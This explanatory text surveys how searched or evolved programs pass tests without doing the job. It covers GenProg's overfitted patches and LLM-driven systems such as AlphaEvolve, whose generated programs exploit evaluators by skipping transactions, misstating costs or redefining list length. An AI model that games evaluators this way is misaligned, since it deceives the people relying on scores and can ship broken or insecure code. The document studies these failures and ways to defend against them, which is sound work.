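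A good program may also need to stop at the right moment. The designers of the robot that waited and then ran would have been happy for it to walk to the target early and stand still there instead. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms earned points for following a trail and lost points for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step past the end. But one organism evolved a way to count its steps and stopped at the end of the trail.

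When a search returns a null program, the person running it can often find out whether the search failed by writing a simple active program by hand and scoring it. For the collecting robot, this might be a few lines that drive forward and turn away from walls. If the handwritten program scores above zero, the search missed better programs. If it scores below zero but the person still prefers it to a robot that stands still, the fitness function does not match the intended goal.

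## How do programs pass their tests without doing the job?

A robot that stands still can win because every robot that moves scores worse. Other useless programs win with a perfect score. Scoring a program requires a test that defines success, and often reference answers, a simulator and a set of inputs. A flaw in any of these can let a useless program pass.

The anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected include a case of each.

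### The test: an empty list is never out of order

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Lab tried GenProg, the program-repair system, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the tests.

The test amounts to a rule about neighbours: no number may be larger than the one after it. An empty list has no neighbours, so it can't break the rule. Many other useless programs would pass too. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2:

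| Program | Output | In order? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes |
| Returns the list unchanged | 3, 1, 2 | no | no |
| Returns only the first number | 3 | yes | no |
| Always returns 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 | yes | no |
| Always returns an empty list | nothing | yes | no |

Lehman and colleagues point out that people write tests with human programmers in mind. A person who makes a mistake in a sorting program usually gets the order wrong and rarely loses all the numbers, so checking the order is reasonable. But a search also tries programs that no person would write, such as one that returns an empty list, which passes a check on order. Returning an empty list may take a single edit at the top of the program, while a real repair needs the right change in the right place.

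### The reference data: a program that deleted the answers

In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. This is a much stricter test than checking the order of a list. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers read the code and saw that the programs were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and the evaluator gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing, so the others got one too.

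Running the deleting program once was enough to ruin the run, even if the program never spread through the population. From then on every program got the same score, so selection could not favor better ones, and removing the deleting program would not have restored the files. Two mistakes made this possible: the candidates could change the files used to judge them, and the evaluator treated a missing answer as a match.

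### The simulator: a brake with too much force

In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums to slow the plane smoothly. A simulator calculated the forces on the plane, hook, cable and pilot, and smaller forces earned a better score. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced programs with nearly perfect scores almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

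He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The winning programs created a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a five-digit odometer does after 99,999 kilometres. Zero force meant no stress, which earned a perfect score, though a real brake that behaved this way would have been extremely dangerous.

Below the overflow point, braking harder makes the score worse, so a search that took small steps would move away from this flaw. The near-perfect scores came so early that some of the first random programs presumably already braked hard enough to cause the overflow.

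Fixing one flaw in a simulator may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration.

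### The inputs: food, then poison, then food

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to study how learning one task can erase what a network learned before. Each network was shown a series of objects, and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. In every generation, the researchers randomly reassigned which objects were edible, so that a network had to learn this during its lifetime and could not inherit the answer.

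Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other object without telling them apart. If food and poison were equally likely at every step, this rule would be right only half the time. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order. Testing the networks on new objects would not have revealed the problem if food and poison had still alternated.

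Charles Ofria had a related problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to remove every mutation that made an organism copy itself faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rates eventually rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as in the main experiment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms now performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved this by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the main experiment.

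Some suspiciously good results are legitimate. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution to the multiplexer problem that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution was right on every possible input. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them.

### How GenProg repairs a program

Automatic program repair provides better evidence than anecdotes, because researchers have examined whole sets of results. *GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that needs only a faulty program and its tests. The passing tests represent what the program must keep doing, and at least one other test fails because of the bug.

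GenProg evolves patches, which are short lists of edits to the existing code. It works as follows:

1. It runs the tests and records which statements the failing ones use, since the fault is probably among them.
2. It makes a population of random patches. Each edit deletes some code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests, and adds up the tests passed, with weights.
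4. It selects, recombines and mutates the better patches until one passes every test or the time runs out.
5. It strips out edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

GenProg copies any code it inserts from the program it is repairing, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often has the right code somewhere else. This makes the search space far smaller than the space of all programs, but GenProg can still delete any statement in the suspect code.

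GenProg's candidates tie so often partly because most of the programs in its main evaluation failed only one test. A complete repair of such a program therefore passed only one more test than the original.

### What happened when the tests ran properly

GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues reran the tests on the 414 patches behind that figure and compared the actual outputs with the correct ones (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015). Only 110 patches, covering 18 defects, passed, and only five, covering two defects, were correct.

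So 304 patches had failed the tests that were supposed to have approved them. Most of these patches were for two programs. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error. They did not check the image, and they let through 137 bad patches out of 155.

The tests for the programming language PHP had a fault closer to the deleted-file case. The test script was written in PHP, and the evaluator ran it with the patched version of PHP, so a patch could change how the script behaved. If the patch made the script crash in a certain way, the evaluator recorded a pass. GenProg had reportedly fixed 28 PHP defects, but when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only five of those defects had a patch that passed.

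The other 105 wrong patches passed every test without any fault in the evaluation, because there were too few tests. Of all 110 passing patches, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, or as adding one statement that made a function or the whole program stop early.

Deleting a faulty safety check can make a program pass its tests. Suppose a program checks its input for dangerous values, but the check also rejects a harmless value, so the test that supplies it fails. If no test supplies a dangerous value, deleting the check makes every test pass. In libtiff, the patches deleted a faulty check in this way and reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

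Qi and colleagues then repaired the evaluator, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none, so the better tests ruled out wrong patches but didn't lead the search to correct ones.

One reason may be that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. The search space of SPR, a later system that can make more kinds of edits, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were also in GenProg's. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) adds that for the defects where GenProg had only wrong patches, the correct ones found by SPR and its successor Prophet were also outside GenProg's space, so GenProg could not have selected them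 however it scored patches.

### Kali, a system that can only delete

If nearly all the passing patches just removed something, perhaps the evolutionary search was unnecessary. To find out, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which only removes functionality. It can delete a statement, make a function return early, or force an "if" to take the same branch every time. It ranks the statements most likely to contain the fault and tries these changes in a fixed order. It never needed to consider more than 1,700 patches for a defect, and it typically found one that passed within tens of minutes.

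The table compares Kali with GenProg and two other systems. RSRepair tries random edits without evolution, and AE tries edits in a fixed order.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE | Kali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the evaluation | 105 | 24 | 105 | 105 |
| Defects with a patch that passes properly run tests | 18 | 10 | 27 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Passing patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 of 110 | 37 of 44 | 22 of 27 | all |

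Kali did at least as well as the other systems on both counts. Three of its patches were correct, because deleting code is the right fix for some bugs. In two of those three cases, the programmers' own fix also just removed an "if" statement. But Kali's other 24 patches passed the tests without being correct. Kali could never add a feature or correct a formula, yet it passed the tests for about a quarter of the defects, so passing these tests was weak evidence that a patch was correct.

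The benchmark was also harder than it looked. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the program did, not bugs. A repair system would have had to guess each new feature from its tests.

Qi's co-authors Fan Long and Martin Rinard had a stake in the result, because they built SPR and Prophet, which compete with GenProg. But for each patch they called wrong, they had a test that it failed, and many of those tests were already in the original suites.

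### Patches on tests the search never saw

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the problem differently, on programs small enough to test thoroughly. Their co-author Claire Le Goues was one of GenProg's creators. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a model solution.

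The study used the instructor's tests to search for patches and held out the generated tests to evaluate them. GenProg found a patch for 59.9% of the 778 programs that failed some but not all of the instructor's tests. By definition, these patches passed every test used in the search, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, listed in the study under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a slightly higher mean of 72.1%.

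Researchers call it overfitting when a program fits the cases used to select it but fails on others. Overfitting can make a program worse than it was before the repair. This happened to one student's function for returning the middle of three numbers, which failed only when the first number was the largest and the third was the middle one. This time the search used the generated tests, and GenProg added a rule that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, even when the third was not the middle one.

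| Input | Right answer | Student's program | GenProg's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | no answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Three different numbers can appear in six orders, and in three of these the second number is smaller than the first. The new rule is right for only one of those three. Only one of the six tests used in the search, 2, 0, 1, had a second number smaller than the first, and it happened to be in the order the rule gets right. The patch passed all six tests. On the instructor's seven tests, the student's program had passed six, and the "repaired" one passed five.

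Across the study, more complete tests led to better patches, but the source of the tests mattered even more. Patches found with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches found with the generated tests did on the instructor's. Removing unneeded edits made no measurable difference. Combining the outputs of several patches by vote helped only slightly, and only in some cases.

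The students overfitted too. While working on an assignment, they could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions failed some held-out tests, and the difference between them and the automatic repairs was not statistically significant. The students also had the written assignment, which GenProg did not. Researchers including Lo and Le Goues later found overfitting in repair systems that work out patches by logical analysis, so evolution isn't its only source.

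These were very short programs by beginners, and the exact percentages may not apply to professional software. The agreement with Qi and colleagues is still useful because the two studies judged patches by different methods and both found that many passing patches were wrong. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) identifies two common methods, which are inspecting the patches and running independent tests on them. Inspection depends on the researchers' judgment, and independent tests can miss errors.

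The share of patches that are wrong depends on the system and the software. For *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), researchers rewrote GenProg and Kali for Java and tested them, along with a third system, Nopol, on 224 bugs. The paper reports that only eight of the 42 patches examined by hand were clearly correct, though each patch had just one examiner.

Prophet, which learns what a good patch looks like from successful human patches, did much better. In a letter to Communications of the ACM about a December 2019 article, Rinard reported that Prophet produced correct patches for 18 of the 69 real bugs in GenProg's benchmark. It produced wrong patches that passed the tests for another 21, so more than half of its apparent successes were false.

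### When a wrong patch is still useful

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, accepts that tests only partially describe what a program should do. It doesn't discuss the Kali results directly, but it argues that a patch's value depends on how people use it, and that comparing every patch with the programmer's own fix is probably too strict.

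In one example, GenProg repaired OpenLDAP, a directory server that attackers could disable with a certain kind of request. The repair removed a faulty loop that checked very large request tags, the numbers that identify types of request. The patched server could handle only tags up to 127, while the programmers' fix had no such limit. Since OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, the two versions behave identically in practice.

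GenProg also closed a security hole in a web server, in a PHP function that replaces text, but the function could no longer replace single characters. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share with a changed result was not statistically different from zero. Losing a rarely used feature may be a good trade if an attack is under way and no programmer is available. This argument doesn't apply to the libtiff patches, which opened a security hole.

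A wrong patch may also help a programmer find the fault. Qi and colleagues argue this about Kali, though they don't recommend it for finding correct repairs. They compared its patches with the programmers' eventual changes. Kali had only wrong patches for 24 defects. For 13 of these, a patch changed the same line as the programmers did, and for five, the same function. For five more, the two changes were in different functions but connected, for example because one function called the other. The patch for the remaining defect seemed to offer no useful information.

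This suggests that if deleting a piece of code makes a failing test pass, the fault is probably nearby. But Qi and colleagues didn't test whether the patches helped programmers fix bugs faster. The GenProg retrospective cites a 2024 study that did test how suggested patches affect debugging. Correct patches greatly increased the odds of success, while overfitted ones reduced them by a smaller amount. A deletion may therefore be more helpful as a pointer to the fault than as a proposed repair.

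According to the retrospective, tests are still the usual way to judge automatic repairs in 2025, including those written by language models. It also suggests, based on informal conversations, that programmers have become more willing to accept slightly wrong suggestions from tools such as ChatGPT and correct them.

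## What changes when a language model writes the new programs?

A language model can write new code, whereas GenProg can insert only code already in the program it is repairing, and subtree crossover can only rearrange pieces of the existing population. The loop of scoring and selection stays the same, and some programs still score well without doing the job.

### The loop in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

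Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, presented FunSearch in 2023. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a certain grid one can choose without any three lying in a line, and better rules for packing objects into bins. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025. A person gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in words, a starting program (usually a crude one) and an evaluator. The system then repeats five steps:

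1. It picks some of the better-scoring programs from its store.
2. It puts their code into a prompt, with the problem description and any advice from the person.
3. The language model returns a changed version of the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program within a time limit and computes its score.
5. The system adds the program and its score to the store, where high scorers are more likely to appear in later prompts.

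The language model does not change during a run. Everything the search has gained is in the store and reaches the model only through the prompt.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, reprint a comparison of the two systems by AlphaEvolve's developers. Its main points are:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
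| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Time to evaluate one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can be hours, on many chips at once |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, instructions and feedback |
| Scores | One | One or several |

### What the model adds and what it costs

Crossover cuts programs at random points. A language model works from the problem description and from its training on much human code and mathematics, so the search stays close to programs that a person might write. Sometimes the search starts close to the answer. For one classical inequality, mathematicians have proved that the best function is a bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed one immediately or within two steps. Georgiev and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognised the problem.

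On another solved problem, the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, the model did not seem to recognise the formula. Even with hints, AlphaEvolve reached only about 1.533, while the true value is about 1.5675. So when AlphaEvolve matches a published result, it may be partly because the model had memorised it.

Ordinary source code lacks the protected functions that keep nearly every tree running, and cutting it at a random point would usually leave invalid code. A language model's edits mostly follow the rules of the programming language, which makes it practical to evolve whole files. Many of the programs still fail. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had a model write 8,000 programs for planning data transfers between cloud regions, and 38% returned an error and no score. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*,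 Sander (2026) reports that code generation failed 75% of the time on a different kind of optimization problem.

Each step also takes far more computation. Crossover takes a tiny fraction of a second, but in the evolutionary runs that Oved and colleagues measured with one model, each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for. At that rate, a modest classical run of 50 generations with 500 programs each would use between 400 million and a billion tokens.

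Georgiev and colleagues evolve programs that search for an answer instead of programs that state one, which makes each call to the language model more productive. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can then produce a program that searches millions of candidates with little computation. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so several programs in sequence may contribute to a record.

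This arrangement could give a do-nothing program a high score. If the evaluator scores only the object a program returns, a program that returns its starting object unchanged ties with the record. Scoring the improvement over the starting object instead would give that program zero.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner of Google DeepMind, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most of the problems concern how large or small some quantity can be, and AlphaEvolve searched for objects that make it as large or small as possible. The researchers report, without exact counts, that it rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also set out to report every failure, including problems they tried only briefly, which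 makes the study better evidence than a list of successes.

| Quantity | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal balls that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Peak overlap of a function with its own mirror image (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Relative size of a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number up to a limit (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
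| A limit on how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative (lower is better) | 0.3102 | 0.3216 |

The three improvements are all smaller than 1%, but each beats a published record.

Expert help made a large difference. On the problem about differences, AlphaEvolve beat the old record only after the researchers showed it code for a known construction. On a problem in finite geometry, where smaller sets are better, it at first found only sets that the researchers knew were too large. They ran it again with one added hint, that a certain smaller size was possible, and it eventually found sets of that size. They also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it, so the study measures what mathematicians and AlphaEvolve can do together.

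Cheaper models were sometimes better value. On the mirror-image problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times more per token. Running the cheap model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published record, at a total cost of a few dollars. But on the finite geometry problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a cheap model sometimes beat runs that used only expensive ones, perhaps because weaker suggestions add variety.

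### Does evolution beat asking many times?

These results don't show whether the store and the selection matter. A model that received the same request thousands of times, with no record of earlier attempts, might do just as well.

Oved and colleagues at IBM Research tested this on five tasks. One was to pack circles into a square. Another, the Heilbronn problem, was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. The other three were planning data transfers (Cloudcast), scheduling database transactions, and scheduling work on servers that run language models (PRISM). They ran three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on each task, with 40 runs of 200 steps per system. All three used GPT-5 mini. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the description alone.

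Earlier studies usually compared equal numbers of evolved and independently generated programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes old programs and grows during the run, so each evolved program uses about six times as many tokens as an independent one. At 30,000 tokens per evolved program and 5,000 per independent one, 30 million tokens are enough for 1,000 evolved programs or 6,000 independent ones. Oved and colleagues therefore compared the best scores each method would reach with the same number of tokens, after removing programs that exploited the scoring.

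The table shows the best evolved score divided by the best independent score. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
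| PRISM | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

Of the 15 pairings of a task with a system that used GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 23% to 28% in the three Heilbronn pairings. In the other 12, it led by at most 5% or fell slightly behind. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's advantage largely vanishes once both sides have the same number of tokens and the exploits are removed.

Their figures suggest that comparing at equal tokens instead of equal programs made little difference. With equal programs, 11 of the 15 pairings were already within 5%, and the average ratio was 1.09. With equal tokens, 12 were within 5%, and the average was 1.07. The one large advantage, a fivefold lead in transaction scheduling, disappeared because the winning program was a degenerate solution.

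The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash favour evolution much more. Evolution led in all nine pairings, by 30% on average, even with equal tokens. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the value of the search depends on the model as well as the task. All three models are well behind the best of 2026, so the size of evolution's advantage with current leading models is unknown.

Even the small leads may matter, because a 1% gain can turn a known result in mathematics into a new record, though it makes little difference to someone who just needs a good schedule. The comparison also stopped when the independent programs ran out, after using only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs. By then, doubling the number of independent programs improved their best score by 0 to 3.6%, depending on the task, while the evolved scores were still rising, so a longer comparison would probably favour evolution.

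*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, compares the three evolutionary systems with one another and includes independent sampling only as a reference line. It uses the same tasks and main model, and varies how a budget of up to 8,000 programs is split between many short runs and a few long ones. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each kept the best of 40, so comparing systems on one run each can put the wrong one first. On PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps.

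The companion paper also argues that many steps are wasted. In one of its examples, AdaEvolve reached its best result on transaction scheduling after 40 of the 200 steps. But that result was the degenerate solution, so it is weak evidence of how long a search for a genuine solution should run.

### Records, and where they came from

Other studies report new results from evolution at low cost. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, but without any three rows and three columns that meet only in ones. They ran OpenEvolve on 51 grid sizes, at about $15 to $30 each. For three unsolved sizes, it found a grid that matched the proven upper limit, which settled the answer. It produced lower bounds for 41 other unsolved sizes and matched the known answer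 for four of the seven solved ones.

This is good evidence that the method can produce new mathematics with few resources. It is weaker evidence that evolution helped, because Bhan and colleagues compare their grids with published limits, not with independent samples from the model. As far as they know, nobody had published lower bounds for the unsolved cases, so they had no earlier results to beat.

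Two of the seven programs that found optimal grids do little more than print a finished grid. These constant programs are not degenerate solutions, because the researchers wanted the grid itself.

Sander used Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a program that packs circles of different sizes into a square. The run cost $27.72 and beat ten records in a public database, which accepted the results. However, the starting program had already beaten all ten. The paper's totals imply that it provided at least three quarters of the final margin over the old records. The model's first five attempts raised the total score from 59.39 to 59.96 for $4.96, and the last nine added about 0.02 for $22.76.

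Sander's system also keeps only one current program instead of a population, so it resembles the hill climbing that sometimes beat genetic programming on the ant trail. Oved and colleagues compare full evolutionary systems with a model that is given no earlier attempts, so their comparison can't show whether the population helps or whether giving the model one good program is enough.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs. The starting design had a weighted test error of 3.53%, and the best evolved one reached 2.53%. A design the researchers developed themselves reached 2.64%, a difference from the best evolved design that was well within the noise.

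Part of the apparent progress during that search was luck. A probe's performance depends on the random numbers used to start its training, so the best of 2,500 scores partly reflects a lucky start. Kramár and colleagues think luck explains a large early improvement in the run, and the evolved probes gained less on the final tests than the search scores had suggested. To reduce the noise in the scores, the team had the evaluator train each design several times.

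Together, these studies support using evolution on problems where a good program can be improved many times in small steps, such as the Heilbronn problem. Where a fresh attempt is nearly as good, independent sampling is a sensible first choice.

### Programs that skip the work

The transaction scheduler that seemed five times better than its rivals did almost nothing. Its task was to put three batches of 100 transactions in an order that finishes quickly, and its score was

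score = 1,000,000 / (1 + total time)

One program scheduled one transaction from each batch and ignored the other 297. Its schedule took 46 units of time and scored 21,277. The best program that scheduled every transaction took 227 units and scored 4,386. The evaluator checked that the transactions in the answer were in a valid order, but not that all of them were there. A sorting test that checks only the order of the output has the same flaw, because an empty list passes it.

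OpenEvolve's best scheduler was less extreme. Oved and colleagues report that it left out about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973, ahead of the best complete scheduler.

In their token comparison, Oved and colleagues examined the best program from each run with GPT-5 mini:

| Task | What the degenerate programs did | Runs they won |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Served as few as 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
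| Transaction scheduling | Left transactions out | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misstated the price of sending it | 2 of 113 |
| Circle packing | None found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | None found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check each answer thoroughly, which probably explains the zeros. On the other tasks, most of the degenerate programs were close to null programs.

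Exploits in only three of 120 runs still matter because selection multiplies whatever scores well. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. Keeping only the top program across all 40 AdaEvolve runs would also have meant choosing a scheduler that skipped 99% of the work.

Oved and colleagues removed these programs by checking how much of the work each one did. AdaEvolve's lead in transaction scheduling then fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. In Cloudcast, the simulator had calculated the cost from prices in the program's own plan, so the team compared those prices with the real ones. These checks caught the known exploits, but the team applied most of them after the runs had finished, so no search could find a way around them.

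### Loopholes in the mathematics and the Gemini searches

Georgiev and colleagues ran into a scoring loophole on the first problem they tried, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the overlap numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate badly wrong and earned an impossibly high score. The small formula-fitting task has the same weakness, because a formula can be wrong between the 21 test points without losing any score.

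On similar problems, the researchers allowed only step functions, which are flat over intervals of a fixed width and so can't behave wildly between the points that the evaluator checks. AlphaEvolve then found valid improvements on several published bounds. The researchers did not go back to the first problem, so they don't know whether the change would have worked there.

They also warn about evaluators that test a condition only at selected points or rely on a cheap language model's answers. For one set of problems, they found that a fast evaluator using rounded numbers was easier to exploit than a slower one using exact fractions.

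Kramár and colleagues ran into a simpler flaw in a separate search for prompts to test their safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so the search sometimes favoured prompts that left the server unable to respond. The evaluator in the experiment with the deleted answer files had the same flaw. In the prompt search, the team changed the rule to count a missing response as a failure. They say this "mitigated" the problem but give no rates from before and after the change. They also describe surprising failures of this type as common.

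### A critic that reads the set-up first

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems for three months. They created more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from them. Programs that raised the score without making useful progress were a frequent problem.

In one case, a participant found that a program had created its own type of list and changed how its length was calculated, which Python allows. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list in the usual way gets whatever number the program's code returns. AlphaEvolve doesn't allow programs to edit the evaluator, but that didn't help here because the evaluator relied on an object the program had built.

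The developers had already added a critic, a language model with a list of known loopholes, to catch such problems early. A user describes a problem in words, and an assistant writes the starting program and the evaluator. The user can then test both on a small scale before starting a full run. At this stage the critic checks the set-up against its list and flags any loopholes it finds.

Bäuerle and colleagues report that the critic effectively found common loopholes before a run, and users said it helped them find flaws faster. Loopholes were still common during the runs, however. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The researchers, who all work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge having little evidence of how well their tools work. They did not compare similar experiments with and without the critic, so the number of loopholes it prevented is unknown.

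A critic that works from a list of known loopholes will probably miss new ones. The participants relied on short trial runs to find those. They looked at the scores and at pictures of the results, changed the evaluator, and started again before starting a run of several days. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, and the participants rarely read them. Some were more than 1,000 lines long.

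### Does knowing the goal make loopholes rarer?

Unlike crossover, a language model can use a description of what the person wants, which might prevent degenerate solutions. A model prompted to "schedule all 300 transactions" may be less likely to write a program that schedules three. But selection still uses only the score, so once such a program exists, it spreads as it would in classical genetic programming.

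Making exploits rare may therefore not be enough. If one new program in 1,000 contains an exploit, independently of the others, the chance that at least one appears is 18% in a run of 200 steps, but over 99.9% across 40 such runs. Running a larger search to get a better result also makes an exploit more likely to appear.

We can't tell from the available counts whether a language model's knowledge makes exploits rarer. With GPT-5 mini, three of 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended with a degenerate program. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, Oved and colleagues found none among 118 winning programs, a difference that could easily be chance. They did not run classical genetic programming on the same tasks, so there is no classical rate to compare with.

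There are better reasons to think that a model's knowledge makes some loopholes harder to spot. Redefining the length of a list takes specific programming knowledge, and a random search with a small primitive set could not do it. The Cloudcast programs that misstated their prices did deliver the data, so they passed a check on delivery. Bäuerle and colleagues believe that exploits in AlphaEvolve can be especially ingenious because a language model writes the code. Exploits are also easier to miss in long programs.

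However, classical searches also found obscure loopholes, such as the aircraft brake that caused a number to overflow. Some of the new exploits are crude, and counting the scheduled transactions exposes the worst of them. An exploit that is hard to spot does not imply that the model meant to hide it. Selecting programs by score is enough to explain why such exploits survive, and none of these studies tested whether the model recognised them as exploits.

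A direct test would run three searches with the same flawed evaluator. The first would use random variation, the second a model given only code and scores, and the third a model also given a description of the goal. Researchers could then count the degenerate programs each search produced and measure how long people took to notice them. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

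## How should the score be computed so that a do-nothing program loses?

A do-nothing program wins when most early programs score below it. One remedy is a formula that gives no program a lower score than the do-nothing program. Another is a selection rule that stops one program with a decent total from crowding out the rest. Each remedy also creates new ways to score well without doing the job.

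### Factors that must all be present

Suppose a small wheeled robot should drive around without hitting anything, and its score is 1 − i, where i is the reading of its most active proximity sensor, from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still in open space then scores a perfect 1. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, multiplied three factors instead:

score = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

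V is the average speed of the two wheels, and Δv is the difference between their speeds. Both run from 0 to 1. The factors reward speed, driving straight and keeping away from walls. If any factor is zero, the score is zero.

Nordin and Banzhaf (1995), in *Genetic Programming Controlling a Miniature Robot*, scored the same kind of robot by adding terms. The robot earned "pleasure" for going straight and fast, and lost points for "pain", the sum of its proximity readings. They included the pleasure term to keep the robot from standing still or spinning. Pilat and Oppacher, in *Evolution of Khepera Robotic Controllers with Hierarchical Genetic Programming Techniques*, adapted this score. Their motion term is |m₁| + |m₂| − |m₁ − m₂|, where m₁ and m₂ are the motor speeds. It equals twice the slower wheel's speed if both wheels turn the same way, and zero if they turn in opposite directions.

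The table compares the three scores on hypothetical robots. Wheel speeds are fractions of the maximum, Δv is half the difference between them, and the sum is the motion term minus the proximity readings. The clumsy robot drives straight at half speed but spends half the trial pushing against a wall, with three sensors reading 1. The cruising robot has V = 0.8, Δv = 0.04 and one sensor reading 0.1.

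| Robot | 1 − i | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still in the open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spins at full speed in the open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
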